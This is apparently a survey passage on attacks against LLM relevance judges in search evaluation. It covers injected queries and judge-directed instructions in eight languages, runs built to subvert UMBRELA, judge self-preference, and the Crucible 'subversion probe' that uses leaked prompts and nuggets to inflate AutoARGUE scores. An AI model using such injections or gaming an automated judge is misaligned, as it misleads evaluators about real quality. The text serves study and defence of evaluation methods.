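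An attacker also doesn't need to find a good page to alter. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write passages that answered the queries perfectly, then inserted a random sentence at the start of each. When GPT-4o judged the altered passages, it gave a 3 to 93% of the ones with about 50 words and all of the ones with about 200. They suggest that generated passages score well because they are complete and coherent. However, GPT-4o was judging passages it had written itself, and Llama-3.1-8B gave a 3 to only 1% of the 50-word passages and 23% of the 200-word ones.

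### Instructions to the judge in eight languages

The third main study, *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), tested two newer open-weight judges, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues inserted either the query or an instruction to the judge into passages from the 2022 Deep Learning track. They wrote the insertions in eight languages that differ in script and have very different amounts of text available for training a model. The judges used UMBRELA's prompt and a second one that grades a passage on separate criteria.

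Vo and colleagues report a false-positive rate for each judge, meaning how often it rated a passage's relevance above the human label. Both judges did this often, even without an insertion.

| Language of the insertion | GPT-OSS-20B, query | GPT-OSS-20B, instruction | Qwen3-32B, query | Qwen3-32B, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insertion | 22% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| English | 27% | 69% | 38% | 54% |
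| Arabic | 28% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Hebrew | 27% | 28% | 34% | 51% |
| Irish | 25% | 21% | 31% | 31% |
| Russian | 30% | 38% | 35% | 62% |
| Swahili | 26% | 18% | 30% | 35% |
| Thai | 30% | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| Vietnamese | 31% | 28% | 36% | 54% |

English instructions had the largest effect on GPT-OSS, raising its false-positive rate from 22% to 69%. Instructions in other languages had much less effect, and those in Irish, Swahili and Thai did not raise the rate above the baseline. Instructions in every language raised Qwen3's rate, and Russian raised it further than English, to 62%. The query had a smaller effect on both judges, with rates of at most 31% for GPT-OSS and 38% for Qwen3.

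This is a short, preliminary paper, and some of its figures are inconsistent. The text gives baselines of 19% for GPT-OSS and 23% for Qwen3, both lower than the table's. The difference matters most for the query, which raises the GPT-OSS rate by 3 to 9 points over the table's baseline or 6 to 12 over the text's, whereas English instructions raise it by about 50 points over either baseline. The text also claims that insertions raised false positives in every language and for every model, but the table contradicts this for GPT-OSS.

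Vo and colleagues also don't report results separately for the two prompts, so a reader can't tell whether UMBRELA's did better or worse than the other. A significance test in the paper finds differences between languages and models, but its degrees of freedom would fit three models and eleven languages, and the experiment had two models and eight languages. The difference between a rate of 27% with an English query and 31% with a Vietnamese one, for example, might therefore be noise. The effect of English instructions on both judges is too large to dismiss as noise.

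In 2024, most of the larger models were less affected by an assertion of relevance than by the query, but in 2026 both judges were affected much more by English instructions than by the query. The difference could come from the models or from the wording, since Alaofi and colleagues used a plain assertion and Vo and colleagues adapted their instructions from an online competition about LLM judges. In the 2026 tests, filtering removed most of the effect of instructions but worked less well against other insertions. A judge that resists one kind of insertion may not resist the others, or even another instruction with different wording.

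### Why the studies disagree about keywords

Alaofi and colleagues concluded that query words strongly influence LLM judges, but Tamber and Lin found the influence "generally relatively low or negligible". Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models, passages and measures the two teams used.

The two teams' results agree on GPT-4o, the only model both tested. Alaofi and colleagues found an average grade of 0.00 for random words containing the query, and Tamber and Lin, using a slightly later release, found almost no high grades. The high error rates in Alaofi and colleagues' study came mostly from models that Tamber and Lin did not test, such as GPT-4, Command-R and Llama 3 70B. The closest match among the other judges is between two versions of the same model, Llama 3 8B in the first study and Llama-3.1-8B in the second.

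The prompt is unlikely to explain the difference. Tamber and Lin used the simplest prompt, and GPT-4 gave high grades to random words more often with that prompt than with the others. If the prompt were the cause, their judges should have been easier to fool.

The choice of starting passages probably matters more. Tamber and Lin added the query to random web pages, which usually had nothing to do with it. Alaofi and colleagues also used passages that a search system had returned for the query, such as one about the surname Welsh for a query about where the Welsh language comes from. Because these passages are already close to the topic, inserting the query might be enough to make them seem relevant. Every judge in the 2024 study gave them higher average grades than random words when both contained the whole query, though the difference was tiny for GPT-4.

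A separate test by Tamber and Lin points the same way. When they put the query at the start of passages that GPT-4o had graded 2, 46% rose to 3 and about 6% fell. GPT-4o was therefore quite susceptible to keyword insertion when the passage was already nearly good enough, even though the same change did nothing for unrelated passages. This test also lacked a neutral insertion for comparison, and a human assessor might find a passage slightly clearer if it opened with the question.

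The type of query can also affect the result. On five other collections, Tamber and Lin tested only Llama-3.1-8B as a judge. Inserting the query into scrambled text produced a grade of 2 or above for 40% of passages in a collection of scientific claims and 35% in one of climate claims, but for at most about 2% in collections about finance, health and Covid-19. Tamber and Lin point out that the queries in the first two collections are statements that a reader could verify. Inserting such a query gives the passage a claim on the right subject, whereas inserting a question adds no information.

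The two studies also measured errors differently. Alaofi and colleagues averaged the grades, so a rise from 0 to 1 counted as an error, while Tamber and Lin counted only grades of 2 or 3. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 graded 32% of the rejected passages in the 2024 study above 0 when they contained the whole query, and 46% when they contained its scattered words. Most of these got a 1, and only about 6% in either case got a 2 or a 3, so Tamber and Lin's measure would have shown far fewer errors. The choice of measure can't explain the whole difference between the studies, though, because GPT-4 also gave a 3 to about a quarter of the random-word passages.

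The better measure depends on how the evaluation uses the grades. If only a 2 or 3 counts as relevant, as in the Deep Learning track's binary measures, wrongly grading a passage 1 instead of 0 does not affect a system's score. Under nDCG, the system still gets credit for that passage. For nDCG, the most informative figure would be the average change in grade, measured on the same starting passages for every judge and every kind of insertion. Using the same passages would also allow a fair comparison with sentence insertion, whose apparent strength comes largely from starting with passages that deserved high grades.

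The two teams' keyword results therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Adding the query to an unrelated page does little to raise GPT-4o's grade, but it can raise the grades of some older or smaller judges considerably. Adding it to a page that is already on topic can raise even GPT-4o's grade. This case is probably more important for real evaluations, because search systems are most likely to return pages on the right topic.

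### How common such documents are, and whether they change the order of systems

In these experiments, the researchers choose which passages to alter. The success rates therefore measure how often an alteration works once a judge reads the passage, not how many altered passages a real evaluation would contain.

Surveys of the web give a rough idea of how common embedded instructions are. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 12,075 instructions to language models on 9,676 pages from 285 hosts. Adding two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. These used only 363 different templates, a few of which were very common. The counts include all instructions to language models, and only some of these would be meant to raise a relevance grade.

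Counting them is also difficult, because most of the apparent instructions Google found when it searched the same archive were in research papers, blog posts and articles that discuss the problem. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that Google identified search engine optimisation as one of the purposes, along with pranks, harmless guidance and attempts to keep AI agents away, so some website owners evidently try to influence search through language models. A similar survey of keyword insertion would be even harder, because a query's words also appear on pages that honestly discuss the subject.

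Even if altered pages were common, they would change a ranking of search systems only if some systems returned them more often or ranked them higher than others did. None of the three main studies calculated nDCG for competing runs before and after the changes, or used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting rankings.

Suppose that a query has at least ten documents that deserve a 3, and that only one system returns a particular altered page, at rank 5. The judge grades the page 3 instead of 0. Over the top ten results, the page adds 3/log₂(6), or 1.16, to a DCG whose ideal value is 13.63, so the system's nDCG for that query rises by 0.085. Averaged over 27 queries, the number that assessors judged fully by hand in 2024, the gain is only 0.003. That could reorder two nearly tied runs, but a large jump would require altered pages for many queries, and the other systems would have to miss most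 of those pages.

Research on ranking comes closer to measuring such effects. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted instructions into documents and measured how often a language model changed its preference and how far nDCG over the top ten results changed. However, their models were ordering search results, not grading them for an evaluation. To test judges in a similar way, researchers would have to alter documents in a pool, regrade them and rescore a varied set of runs.

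People would also have to grade the altered passages, which none of the insertion studies described here had them do. This hardly matters for passages of random words, but it does for passages on the right topic because, as Alaofi and colleagues note, earlier research found that matching words influence human assessors too. If an inserted query raised people's grades as much as the judge's, it would not count as a manipulation of the judge, though it might still mislead people about the page.

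The tests so far also cover a narrow range of judges and texts. Most of the passages are short extracts from English web pages, and no study altered the long documents that some test collections use. No study tested the group of models that graded passages for TREC's 2025 track, or any leading model from 2026.

| Study | Judges | Insertions | Languages | Texts altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaofi and colleagues | Nine models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Query, separate query words, assertion of relevance | English | Web passages, random words |
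| Tamber and Lin | GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B | Query, separate query words, random or hateful sentences | English | Web passages, scrambled words, passages written by GPT-4o; for Llama also finance, health, Covid-19, science and climate collections |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-3-8B | Query, sentence containing its words, sentence answering it in other words | English | Web passages |
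| Vo and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B | Query, instruction; rephrased queries and distracting text with a filter | Insertions in eight languages | Web passages |

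## Systems that rank documents with the judge's own signal

A developer can raise the score an LLM judge gives a search system without editing any document, by having the judge or a similar model grade the passages and then sorting them by grade. Unlike inserting keywords, this may also help users, because a model that often agrees with assessors is also a fairly good ranker. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the higher score comes from better results and how much from agreement with the judge. Researchers have studied this with real runs at TREC, with a simulated track in which every system copies the judge, and with rankings built from human labels.

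### Why a judge is also a ranker

Soboroff argues that searching and judging are the same task. If so, an evaluation compares two sets of predictions about relevance, one from the system and one from the assessor, and treats the assessor's as the truth. The score therefore measures how closely the system agrees with the source of the labels, and the calculation would work equally well if the system's output were treated as the truth instead.

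From this Soboroff derives a simple theorem. A run built from the labels themselves, listing all the passages graded 3 first, then those graded 2, and so on, gets an nDCG of 1. No run can score higher, because nDCG divides by the DCG of this ordering. If the labels come from a language model, a system that finds the same passages and sorts them by that model's grades will get a perfect score. A system that is better than the model has to disagree with it about some passages, and loses points for doing so. Soboroff calls this a ceiling on performance. He expects newer and better models to score below the older model that produced the labels.

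Human labels also limit the performance that an evaluation can measure, since a system loses points for finding a relevant passage that the assessor rejected. Soboroff accepts this because he thinks search engines should aim to understand queries and documents as well as people do. He also notes that a second assessor, scored as a search system, would get less than a perfect score because people disagree about relevance.

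In an experiment published in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues drew documents at random from TREC's pools and declared them relevant, instead of using an assessor's labels. The best systems then looked like the worst ones. Other researchers later explained that the random labels rewarded systems for returning what many other systems returned, while the best systems did well by finding documents the others had missed.

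Soboroff allows one exception, which is that a model can produce useful labels if it knows more about relevance than the systems it scores, for example because its developers trained it on human labels for the same queries. In 2023, Faggioli and colleagues similarly expected judges to be larger than the models used for ranking, since a search engine, unlike a judge, has to answer quickly and cheaply. But this size difference can disappear in an evaluation campaign, where nobody is waiting for the results. One run at TREC 2024 took about 12 minutes and cost about $1 per query.

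### Two runs from Waterloo

That run was uwc1, which ranked 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under NIST's assessors. According to Clarke and Dietz, the WaterlooClarke team at the University of Waterloo designed it to subvert automatic judging. The team collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs. It then had GPT-4o, the model UMBRELA uses, grade them with a different prompt from UMBRELA's and compare the best ones in pairs.

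In another run, uwc2, the team used GPT-4o to grade only the top 25 passages of the track's baseline run, then reordered them by grade. This moved the baseline from 7th to 3rd place under UMBRELA and from 9th to 4th under the assessors. To the extent that places can measure the improvement, it was at least as large under the assessors as under UMBRELA. By that standard, uwc2 was not a manipulation, even though it used the same model as the judge.

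One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4o could choose from only 25 passages per query for uwc2, but up to 300 for uwc1. Suppose that the model wrongly gives a score of 3 to 5% of non-relevant passages. If 15 of the 25 passages are non-relevant, fewer than one will get an undeserved 3 on average. If 240 of the 300 are non-relevant, 12 will, which is enough to fill the top ten. Searching more widely finds more good passages, but also more that the model misjudges. The two runs also differed in their prompts and in the use of paired comparisons, so we can't tell from the published results which difference mattered most.

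The gap between 5th and 28th place is large, but it comes from a single run and from human labels for only 27 queries. It also doesn't show how many places the run gained from the judge's signal. TREC's list of runs includes uwc0, which merged the preliminary runs without GPT-4o's grades, but Clarke and Dietz don't report its rank under either UMBRELA or the assessors. If both had ranked uwc0 around 28th, GPT-4o's grades would have gained the team 23 places under UMBRELA and none under the assessors. If UMBRELA had ranked uwc0 near the top, the grades would explain much less of the gap.

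TREC's description of uwc1 covers only how the team made the run, and an honest team trying to build the best possible ranking could have submitted the same description. Organisers therefore could not have identified the run as an attack from its method, and needed the human labels to see that anything was wrong.

### What happens when every system copies the judge

Clarke and Dietz then simulated a track in which every team used UMBRELA as the last step of its system. They reordered each submitted run by the labels UMBRELA had produced for the track, keeping the original order among passages with the same grade. They scored the new runs twice, once with the same UMBRELA labels and once with human labels.

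The reordering consistently improved the runs according to the human labels, but it made UMBRELA a much worse judge. Among the top 60 systems, tau between the UMBRELA and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.63, so the two sets of scores ordered 18% of system pairs differently, up from 8%. Tau was 0.38 among the top ten systems and −0.40 among the top five. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 under the human labels.

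A constructed example shows how a judge can improve every system and still become unable to compare them. An assessor grades a query's three passages, A, B and C, as 3, 0 and 0. The judge grades them 3, 3 and 0, so it is wrong only about B. System X returns the passages in the order A, C, B, and system Y returns them in the order C, B, A. After reordering by the judge's grades, X returns A, B, C and Y returns B, A, C.

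| System | Judge's nDCG before | Judge's nDCG after | Human nDCG before | Human nDCG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Before the reordering, the judge correctly scored X higher. Afterward, it gives both systems a perfect score, although a person would still find X much better. The reordering removed every difference the judge could detect and left the one caused by its mistake. In real data, systems can still score differently because some miss passages that the judge grades highly, but scores near the top differ little.

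The negative tau among the top five systems is the weakest evidence because it rests on only ten pairs, and UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed on seven of them. Two unrelated orderings of five systems would give a tau of −0.40 or lower about 24% of the time. The result is consistent with UMBRELA's scores containing no useful information about how the top systems compare, and doesn't show that UMBRELA tends to rank the worse ones higher.

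Clarke and Dietz also don't give the original tau for the top ten or the top five, so it is unclear how much the reordering lowered those values. Tau fell from 0.51 to 0.44 for the top 20, a change in about seven of the 190 pairs of systems, and from 0.56 to 0.49 for the top 15. Copying the judge therefore made the already poor agreement about the leading systems only somewhat worse. It most clearly damaged the wider comparison of 60 systems, which UMBRELA had previously handled well.

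The human-label ranking of the top systems may also have been unreliable, because the twelve systems with near-perfect automatic scores were within 0.04 of each other when scored with human labels.

Only part of the difference between 0.95 and about 0.70 comes from copying. UMBRELA was more lenient than the human assessors even before the reordering, and one of the original runs scored 0.81 under UMBRELA and 0.63 under human labels. Measuring the inflation caused by copying would require subtracting the gap that each of the twelve systems had before the reordering, which Clarke and Dietz do not report.

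The simulation is extreme because every system used the judge's exact labels. In 2024, a team would have had to produce its own labels, which would have matched UMBRELA's only approximately. The organisers have since published UMBRELA's labels for all 301 queries in TREC RAG's *TREC 2024 RAG UMBRELA Qrels Released* ("qrels" are relevance labels), so a later user of the collection could copy them exactly. Ranking with published labels would be cheating, whether a person or a model had produced them. But running UMBRELA oneself is an ordinary reranking method, and TREC generally lets participants use any automatic reranking method.

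Clarke and Dietz see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which they quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If UMBRELA's score becomes the target, developers have a strong reason to build the judge into their systems, and its agreement with assessors on earlier runs is no longer evidence of how well it will score new ones. Clarke and Dietz predict that agreement will decline further as developers find subtler ways to use such judges than reordering a finished list. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes this process as a spiral of co-adaptation.

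### Gemini as the judge of rankings built from human labels

Both studies used systems that copied the judge closely. Balog and colleagues asked whether judges also favour systems that use a different language model. They took queries from TREC's Deep Learning tracks, 43 from 2019 and 54 from 2020, and used BM25 to retrieve 100 passages for each. Seven rerankers based on language models reordered the passages. Some scored one passage at a time, and others compared passages in pairs.

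The researchers also needed good rankings made without a language model, so they built some from the assessors' labels. The "perfect" ranking sorted the retrieved passages by human grade. They made five others deliberately worse by swapping one or two of the best passages for the same number from the bottom of the list. The judges were four older versions of Google's Gemini, with a prompt based on UMBRELA's. The small Gemini 1 Nano agreed with the assessors no better than chance, and the researchers set its results aside.

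The table gives nDCG over the top ten for some of the rankings, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the LLM judge.

| Ranking | 2019, assessors | 2019, Gemini | 2020, assessors | 2020, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | 0.483 | 0.719 |
| RankT5, a reranker trained on labelled data | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.696 | 0.899 |
| Paired comparisons by FLAN-UL2 | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.718 | 0.917 |
| Paired comparisons by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | 0.699 | 0.933 |
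| Human labels, perfect | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.824 |
| Human labels, second and third passages swapped out | 0.739 | 0.771 | 0.706 | 0.765 |

On the 2019 queries, the perfect ranking scored 0.145 higher than the Gemini-based reranker under human labels but 0.083 lower under Gemini 1.5 Pro. In both years, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored all seven rerankers above the perfect ranking. In 2019, assessors gave the damaged ranking (last row) almost the same score as the Gemini-based reranker, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the damaged ranking 0.176 lower. Balog and colleagues call this "a clear and substantial bias" towards rankers based on language models and say that judges severely underestimate other systems.

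The scores for BM25 do not fit that conclusion well. BM25 uses no language model, yet under Gemini's judgments its score rose about as much as the rerankers' scores did. In 2019, BM25 gained 0.206 and the seven rerankers gained between 0.185 and 0.214. In 2020, BM25 gained 0.236 and the rerankers gained between 0.199 and 0.239. The rerankers had less room to rise, however. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the Gemini-based reranker gained far more than BM25 in 2019 (79% against 42%), so whether this counts as favouritism depends on whether gains are measured in points or as a share of that distance.

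On the 2019 queries, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the assessors ordered 42 of the 91 pairs of rankings differently, which gives a tau of only 0.08. In 37 of those 42 pairs, one ranking came from human labels and the other from a language model. Without the artificial rankings, which leaves BM25 and the seven rerankers, Gemini and the assessors disagree on just 2 of 28 pairs, and tau is 0.86. The experiment therefore shows a serious problem only if the rankings built from human labels are a fair substitute for a strong system that doesn't use a language model, and it included no real system of that kind.

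There is better evidence that Gemini favoured its own family, though the effect is smaller. On the 2020 queries, human assessors scored two rerankers that used Google's older FLAN models slightly higher than the Gemini-based reranker, but Gemini 1 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro all ranked the Gemini-based reranker first. In both years, Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels made the Gemini-based reranker significantly better than the FLAN-UL2 reranker, while human labels showed no significant difference. This comparison involves no artificial ranking, but it covers only one Gemini-based reranker on two small sets of queries, and the human scores were close enough that the reranker's true rank is uncertain.

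Gemini judges also misordered some of the artificial rankings that differed only slightly. Every difference between these rankings was statistically significant under human labels, but the three larger Gemini judges reversed three of the 15 pairs in 2019 and one in 2020. Bias towards rankers that use a language model cannot explain these reversals, because none of the artificial rankings used one.

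### No sign of a preference for machine-written text

A judge might also favour language models by giving higher grades to text they generated. The ranking experiment could not test this because every system reordered the same passages, which people had written before language models were common. Balog and colleagues therefore took 4,000 query-passage pairs, with equal numbers at each human-assigned grade, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro then graded both versions.

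The rewritten passages did not get higher grades, and slightly more of them got low ones. When the researchers replaced the passages in the perfect ranking with the rewritten versions, keeping the same order, its nDCG went from 0.883 to 0.868 on the 2019 queries and from 0.818 to 0.825 on the 2020 queries. Neither change was significant. Rewriting also hardly affected RankT5's scores for most passages, and the few changes went in both directions equally.

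The main comparison gives 0.864 rather than 0.883 for the same perfect ranking, judge and 2019 queries. Balog and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy, which is larger than the effect of the rewriting. They also assumed, based on human checks from an earlier study, that rewriting did not change the passages' relevance. The result is still good evidence against a large preference for machine-written text in these two models. It does not cover passages that a model writes from scratch to answer a query. GPT-4o graded such passages very highly in Tamber and Lin's experiment.

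### What a second assessor would do to the perfect ranking

The perfect ranking had an unfair advantage under the human labels because the researchers had built it from them, just as a system that copies UMBRELA has an unfair advantage when UMBRELA is the judge. Its score of 0.892 fell short of 1 only because BM25 had missed some relevant passages. Any other judge, human or machine, would disagree with some of the labels and score the ranking lower. Part of the reversal that Balog and colleagues found therefore comes from the experiment's design, and only a second human judge could show how large that part is.

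*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) provides something close to this control. Eight information retrieval researchers relabeled passages for the same 43 queries from 2019, with two new annotators for each query. The queries were short and came without explanations, so annotators understood them differently. For a query about the types of a speech disorder that cerebral palsy can cause, one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined someone with medical knowledge who needed specific types, and rejected nearly every passage.

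The researchers then turned the new labels into rankings and scored them with TREC's official labels. Ranking by the average of the two new grades gave an nDCG of 0.81 over the top ten results, ranking by the lower grade gave 0.76, and ranking by the higher grade gave 0.79. Each ranking would have been perfect under its own labels, so scoring it with labels from a different group of people lowered its score by about a fifth. Parry and colleagues report that the leading rerankers based on language models score between 0.78 and 0.80 on the same queries when they follow a strong first search step.

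When one person ranks the documents and another judges them, the human ranking scores between 0.04 below and 0.03 above the best rerankers. This suggests that a second assessor would have removed most or all of the perfect ranking's lead. The perfect ranking was 0.145 ahead of the Gemini-based reranker under its own labels and 0.083 behind it under Gemini 1.5 Pro. On this rough comparison, well over half of that change would have happened with another human judge, and the rest would still need an explanation.

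The comparison is rough because the two studies did not rank the same passages. Parry and colleagues' best rerankers started from a better search than BM25. Their annotators had an easier task than a real search system because they saw every passage that the official assessor had graded 1 or higher but only a sample of the rejected ones. If they had ranked all the rejected passages too, the new human rankings might have scored lower, which would make the built-in part of the reversal even larger.

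Agreement on individual labels also gives little reason to think that Gemini scored the perfect ranking lower than a second person would have. With grades merged into relevant and not relevant, Cohen's kappa was between 0.28 and 0.31 for the official and new human labels, depending on the group of annotators, and 0.46 for the official labels and Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The many obviously irrelevant passages that Parry and colleagues left out probably raised Gemini's figure, so it doesn't show that Gemini was the better assessor.

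But a second person would probably not have raised the scores of BM25 and the rerankers by 0.2. In Parry and colleagues' study, the new labels generally lowered the systems' scores. Gemini's increases reflect its leniency, which Yu and colleagues also found in other models. A lenient judge accepts passages that the assessor rejected, which raises the scores of systems that rank those passages highly. The perfect ranking puts those passages last by design. Leniency and this built-in disadvantage could therefore explain much of the reversal without any special preference for language-model rankers.

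That would leave a preference for the particular passages on which the ranker and the judge make the same mistake. To test for this directly, someone could take a ranking made from the new human labels and one from a reranker based on a language model, then score both with an LLM judge and with the official labels. Neither ranking would have used the official labels, so neither would have a built-in advantage when scored with them. If the two scored equally on the official labels but the LLM judge scored the reranker much higher, bias would be the most likely cause. Parry and colleagues have published their labels, so the test would need no further human work.

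Their study also found a tau of 0.88 between the system rankings from official and new human labels, so the general order was stable. But rerankers that used a language model, or that had learned from one, changed rank the most. Rerankers based on GPT-4o fell significantly when they reordered BM25's results and were more stable when the first search was better. A different group of assessors might therefore have ranked uwc1 noticeably above or below 28th.

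### Rerankers that judge one another

In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used each of eight rerankers as both a ranker and a judge, rather than constructing artificial rankings. The rerankers came from three families: monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1, which writes out its reasoning before it decides. Each judge scored nine runs, one from BM25 alone and eight from BM25 followed by each reranker.

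When these rerankers judged the runs submitted to the Deep Learning tracks from 2019 to 2023, they matched or beat UMBRELA in about 40% to 50% of comparisons with human labels. For the 2022 runs, with systems ranked by mean average precision, a Rank1 model with 14 billion parameters reached a tau of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for UMBRELA. An organiser who relied on such a test could reasonably have chosen one of the rerankers as the judge.

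Every judge nevertheless tended to give its own reranker the highest score, as Soboroff's theorem predicts. A RankLLaMA judge labels a passage relevant if the passage's RankLLaMA score exceeds a threshold, and the RankLLaMA reranker sorts passages by the same score. Every passage the judge labels relevant therefore ranks above every passage it labels irrelevant. The reranker loses points only when BM25 fails to retrieve a passage that the judge labels relevant.

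The scores for related models are more informative, because the theorem does not guarantee them. Each judge usually placed other members of its own family right after its own reranker. The 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA judge put its own reranker first and the 13-billion-parameter version second, and the larger judge reversed that order, so a real difference in quality can't explain both rankings.

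Judges also tended to favor similar rerankers from other model families. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges usually preferred each other's rerankers to Rank1's, and sometimes scored Rank1 barely above BM25 alone. Under human labels, Rank1 also scored below the other rerankers, but well above BM25. On the 2019 queries, the smallest Rank1 model had a mean average precision of 0.402, compared with 0.248 for BM25. Rank1's score may still be too low, because scoring treats unjudged passages as not relevant, and assessors had never judged about 15% of the passages in that model's top ten. The share was 4% for the smaller RankLLaMA model.

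Preferences of this kind don't seem to extend to every pair of language models. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports that LLM judges accepted many more documents than people did, but were lenient to all systems and didn't favour particular ways of searching. But Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Maik Fröbe and others in which judges modelled on UMBRELA favoured search systems that use language models. The results from Waterloo and from Meng and colleagues more strongly support the narrower claim that a system gains most when it shares the judge's model or a close relative of it.

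It is unknown how strongly current models show this effect. The judges in the TREC and Google experiments were GPT-4o and versions of Gemini up to 1.5, and Rank1 is the only recent family in Meng and colleagues' study. No published study appears to have repeated the field test, the simulation or the Google comparison with a leading model from 2025 or 2026. The Waterloo team also entered the 2025 track, but *WaterlooClarke at TREC 2025* (Huo and Clarke, 2026) describes a search step that used BM25 and two older rerankers from the T5 family rather than another copy of the judge.

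## What an answer-writing system gains from knowing the evaluation's secrets

Developers of an answer-writing system who know how the judge checks a sentence can delete the sentences that would fail. If they also know which facts the judge looks for, they can write exactly those. To measure the value of this knowledge, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, built a report-writing system called Crucible and gave it the secrets of the evaluation that would score it. With all of the secrets, Crucible scored close to 1 on every measure, but it is much less clear that its reports improved.

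### How AutoARGUE scores a report

The judge in these experiments was AutoARGUE, an open-source program that uses a language model to apply ARGUE, a scoring framework proposed in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield et al., 2024). A report request describes what someone wants to know and who they are, and the system answers with a report that cites its sources. For each request, assessors write a list of questions with their correct answers, called nuggets. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, one nugget asks what the lawsuits allege.

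AutoARGUE goes through the report sentence by sentence. One prompt asks the model whether the cited document supports the sentence, and another asks whether the sentence answers a given nugget question correctly. The program then computes four measures and averages them over all requests:

- nugget recall = nuggets covered / nuggets on the human list
- nugget density = nuggets covered / sentences in the report
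- relevant sentences = sentences that cover a nugget / sentences in the report
- citation support = citations that support their sentence / citations in the report

In a constructed example, the human list has ten nuggets, and a system returns eight sentences with one citation each. Five sentences cover a nugget, but two cover the same one, so the report covers four nuggets. The judge accepts six of the eight citations. The developer then deletes the two sentences with rejected citations, neither of which covered a nugget.

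| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nugget recall | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Nugget density | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Relevant sentences | 5/8 = 0.63 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Citation support | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

Three of the four scores rise although the report contains no new information. Readers may still benefit, since the report is shorter and has fewer doubtful claims. But suppose a person agrees with the judge about the two deleted sentences and also rejects two of the remaining citations. By the person's count, citation support rises from 0.50 to 0.67, while the judge's figure rises from 0.75 to 1.00, so only part of the judge's increase is genuine. None of the four scores measures whether the sentences make a readable report.

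### Crucible as a subversion probe

Dietz and colleagues call their method a subversion probe. Researchers add a step to a search or answer-writing system to exploit a suspected weakness of the judge, then compare the system's scores with and without that step. If the judge's scores rise much more than human scores, the probe has found a weakness. If both rise equally, the step is a real improvement and developers should adopt it. The simulation that reordered TREC runs by UMBRELA's labels was an earlier probe. Researchers can also apply probes to many existing systems to produce runs that exploit the judge, which ordinary meta-evaluations lack.

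Crucible suits this purpose because it also works from nuggets. It retrieves documents, uses a language model to guess which questions a good report should answer, and searches the documents for passages that answer them. It then condenses each passage into one cited sentence and keeps the sentences with the highest model confidence. The researchers could therefore add the judge's own checks before this final selection, or replace the guessed nuggets with the human ones, without changing anything else.

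They tested it on 19 report requests from NeuCLIR, TREC's 2024 track on searching across languages. The collection has ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi, with machine translations into English. Assessors read the relevant documents in the original language and wrote about 10 to 20 nuggets per request without help from a language model. A list drafted by a model might already have resembled Crucible's guesses, and the researchers could not then have measured the full effect of a leak. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was both Crucible's writer and AutoARGUE's judge.

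### What each kind of knowledge was worth

Participants in an evaluation nearly always know which measures it uses. To estimate how much this knowledge helps, Dietz and colleagues compared Crucible, which they designed for ARGUE, with GINGER, another nugget-based system designed for a different TREC track. Crucible scored at least 16% higher on every measure, and up to about 100% higher on some.

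This comparison is the weakest of the three because the two systems differ in many other ways. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on Crucible, explains that GINGER's published code does not produce citations, so the researchers had to add them. It reports a nugget recall of 0.584 for Crucible and 0.230 for GINGER, but 0.508 for BulletPoints, an older system that its makers had submitted to NeuCLIR. Much of Crucible's lead over GINGER may therefore come from being built for this type of report, which is ordinary engineering that few people would call an exploit.

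The other two kinds of knowledge allow a cleaner test, since only one part of Crucible changes at a time.

| What the developers know | What they change | Effect under AutoARGUE |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt that checks citations | Delete sentences whose citations fail the check | Citation support rises by 18% to 20% |
| The prompt that checks nuggets | Delete sentences that miss Crucible's own nuggets | Nugget density rises by 11% to 140%, relevant sentences by 3% to 7% |
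| The human nuggets | Use them in place of Crucible's guesses | Nugget recall rises by 44% to 59% |
| The prompts and the human nuggets | All of the above | All four measures reach 0.97 to 0.99 |

The ranges cover short, medium and long reports. Density rose by 140% in the long reports, where Crucible could include up to 20 sentences per nugget and so had more surplus text to delete. Knowing the prompts did not generally improve recall, because a filter can only remove sentences. Dietz and colleagues describe the evidence on prompts as a weak signal and consider leaked nuggets the most serious threat.

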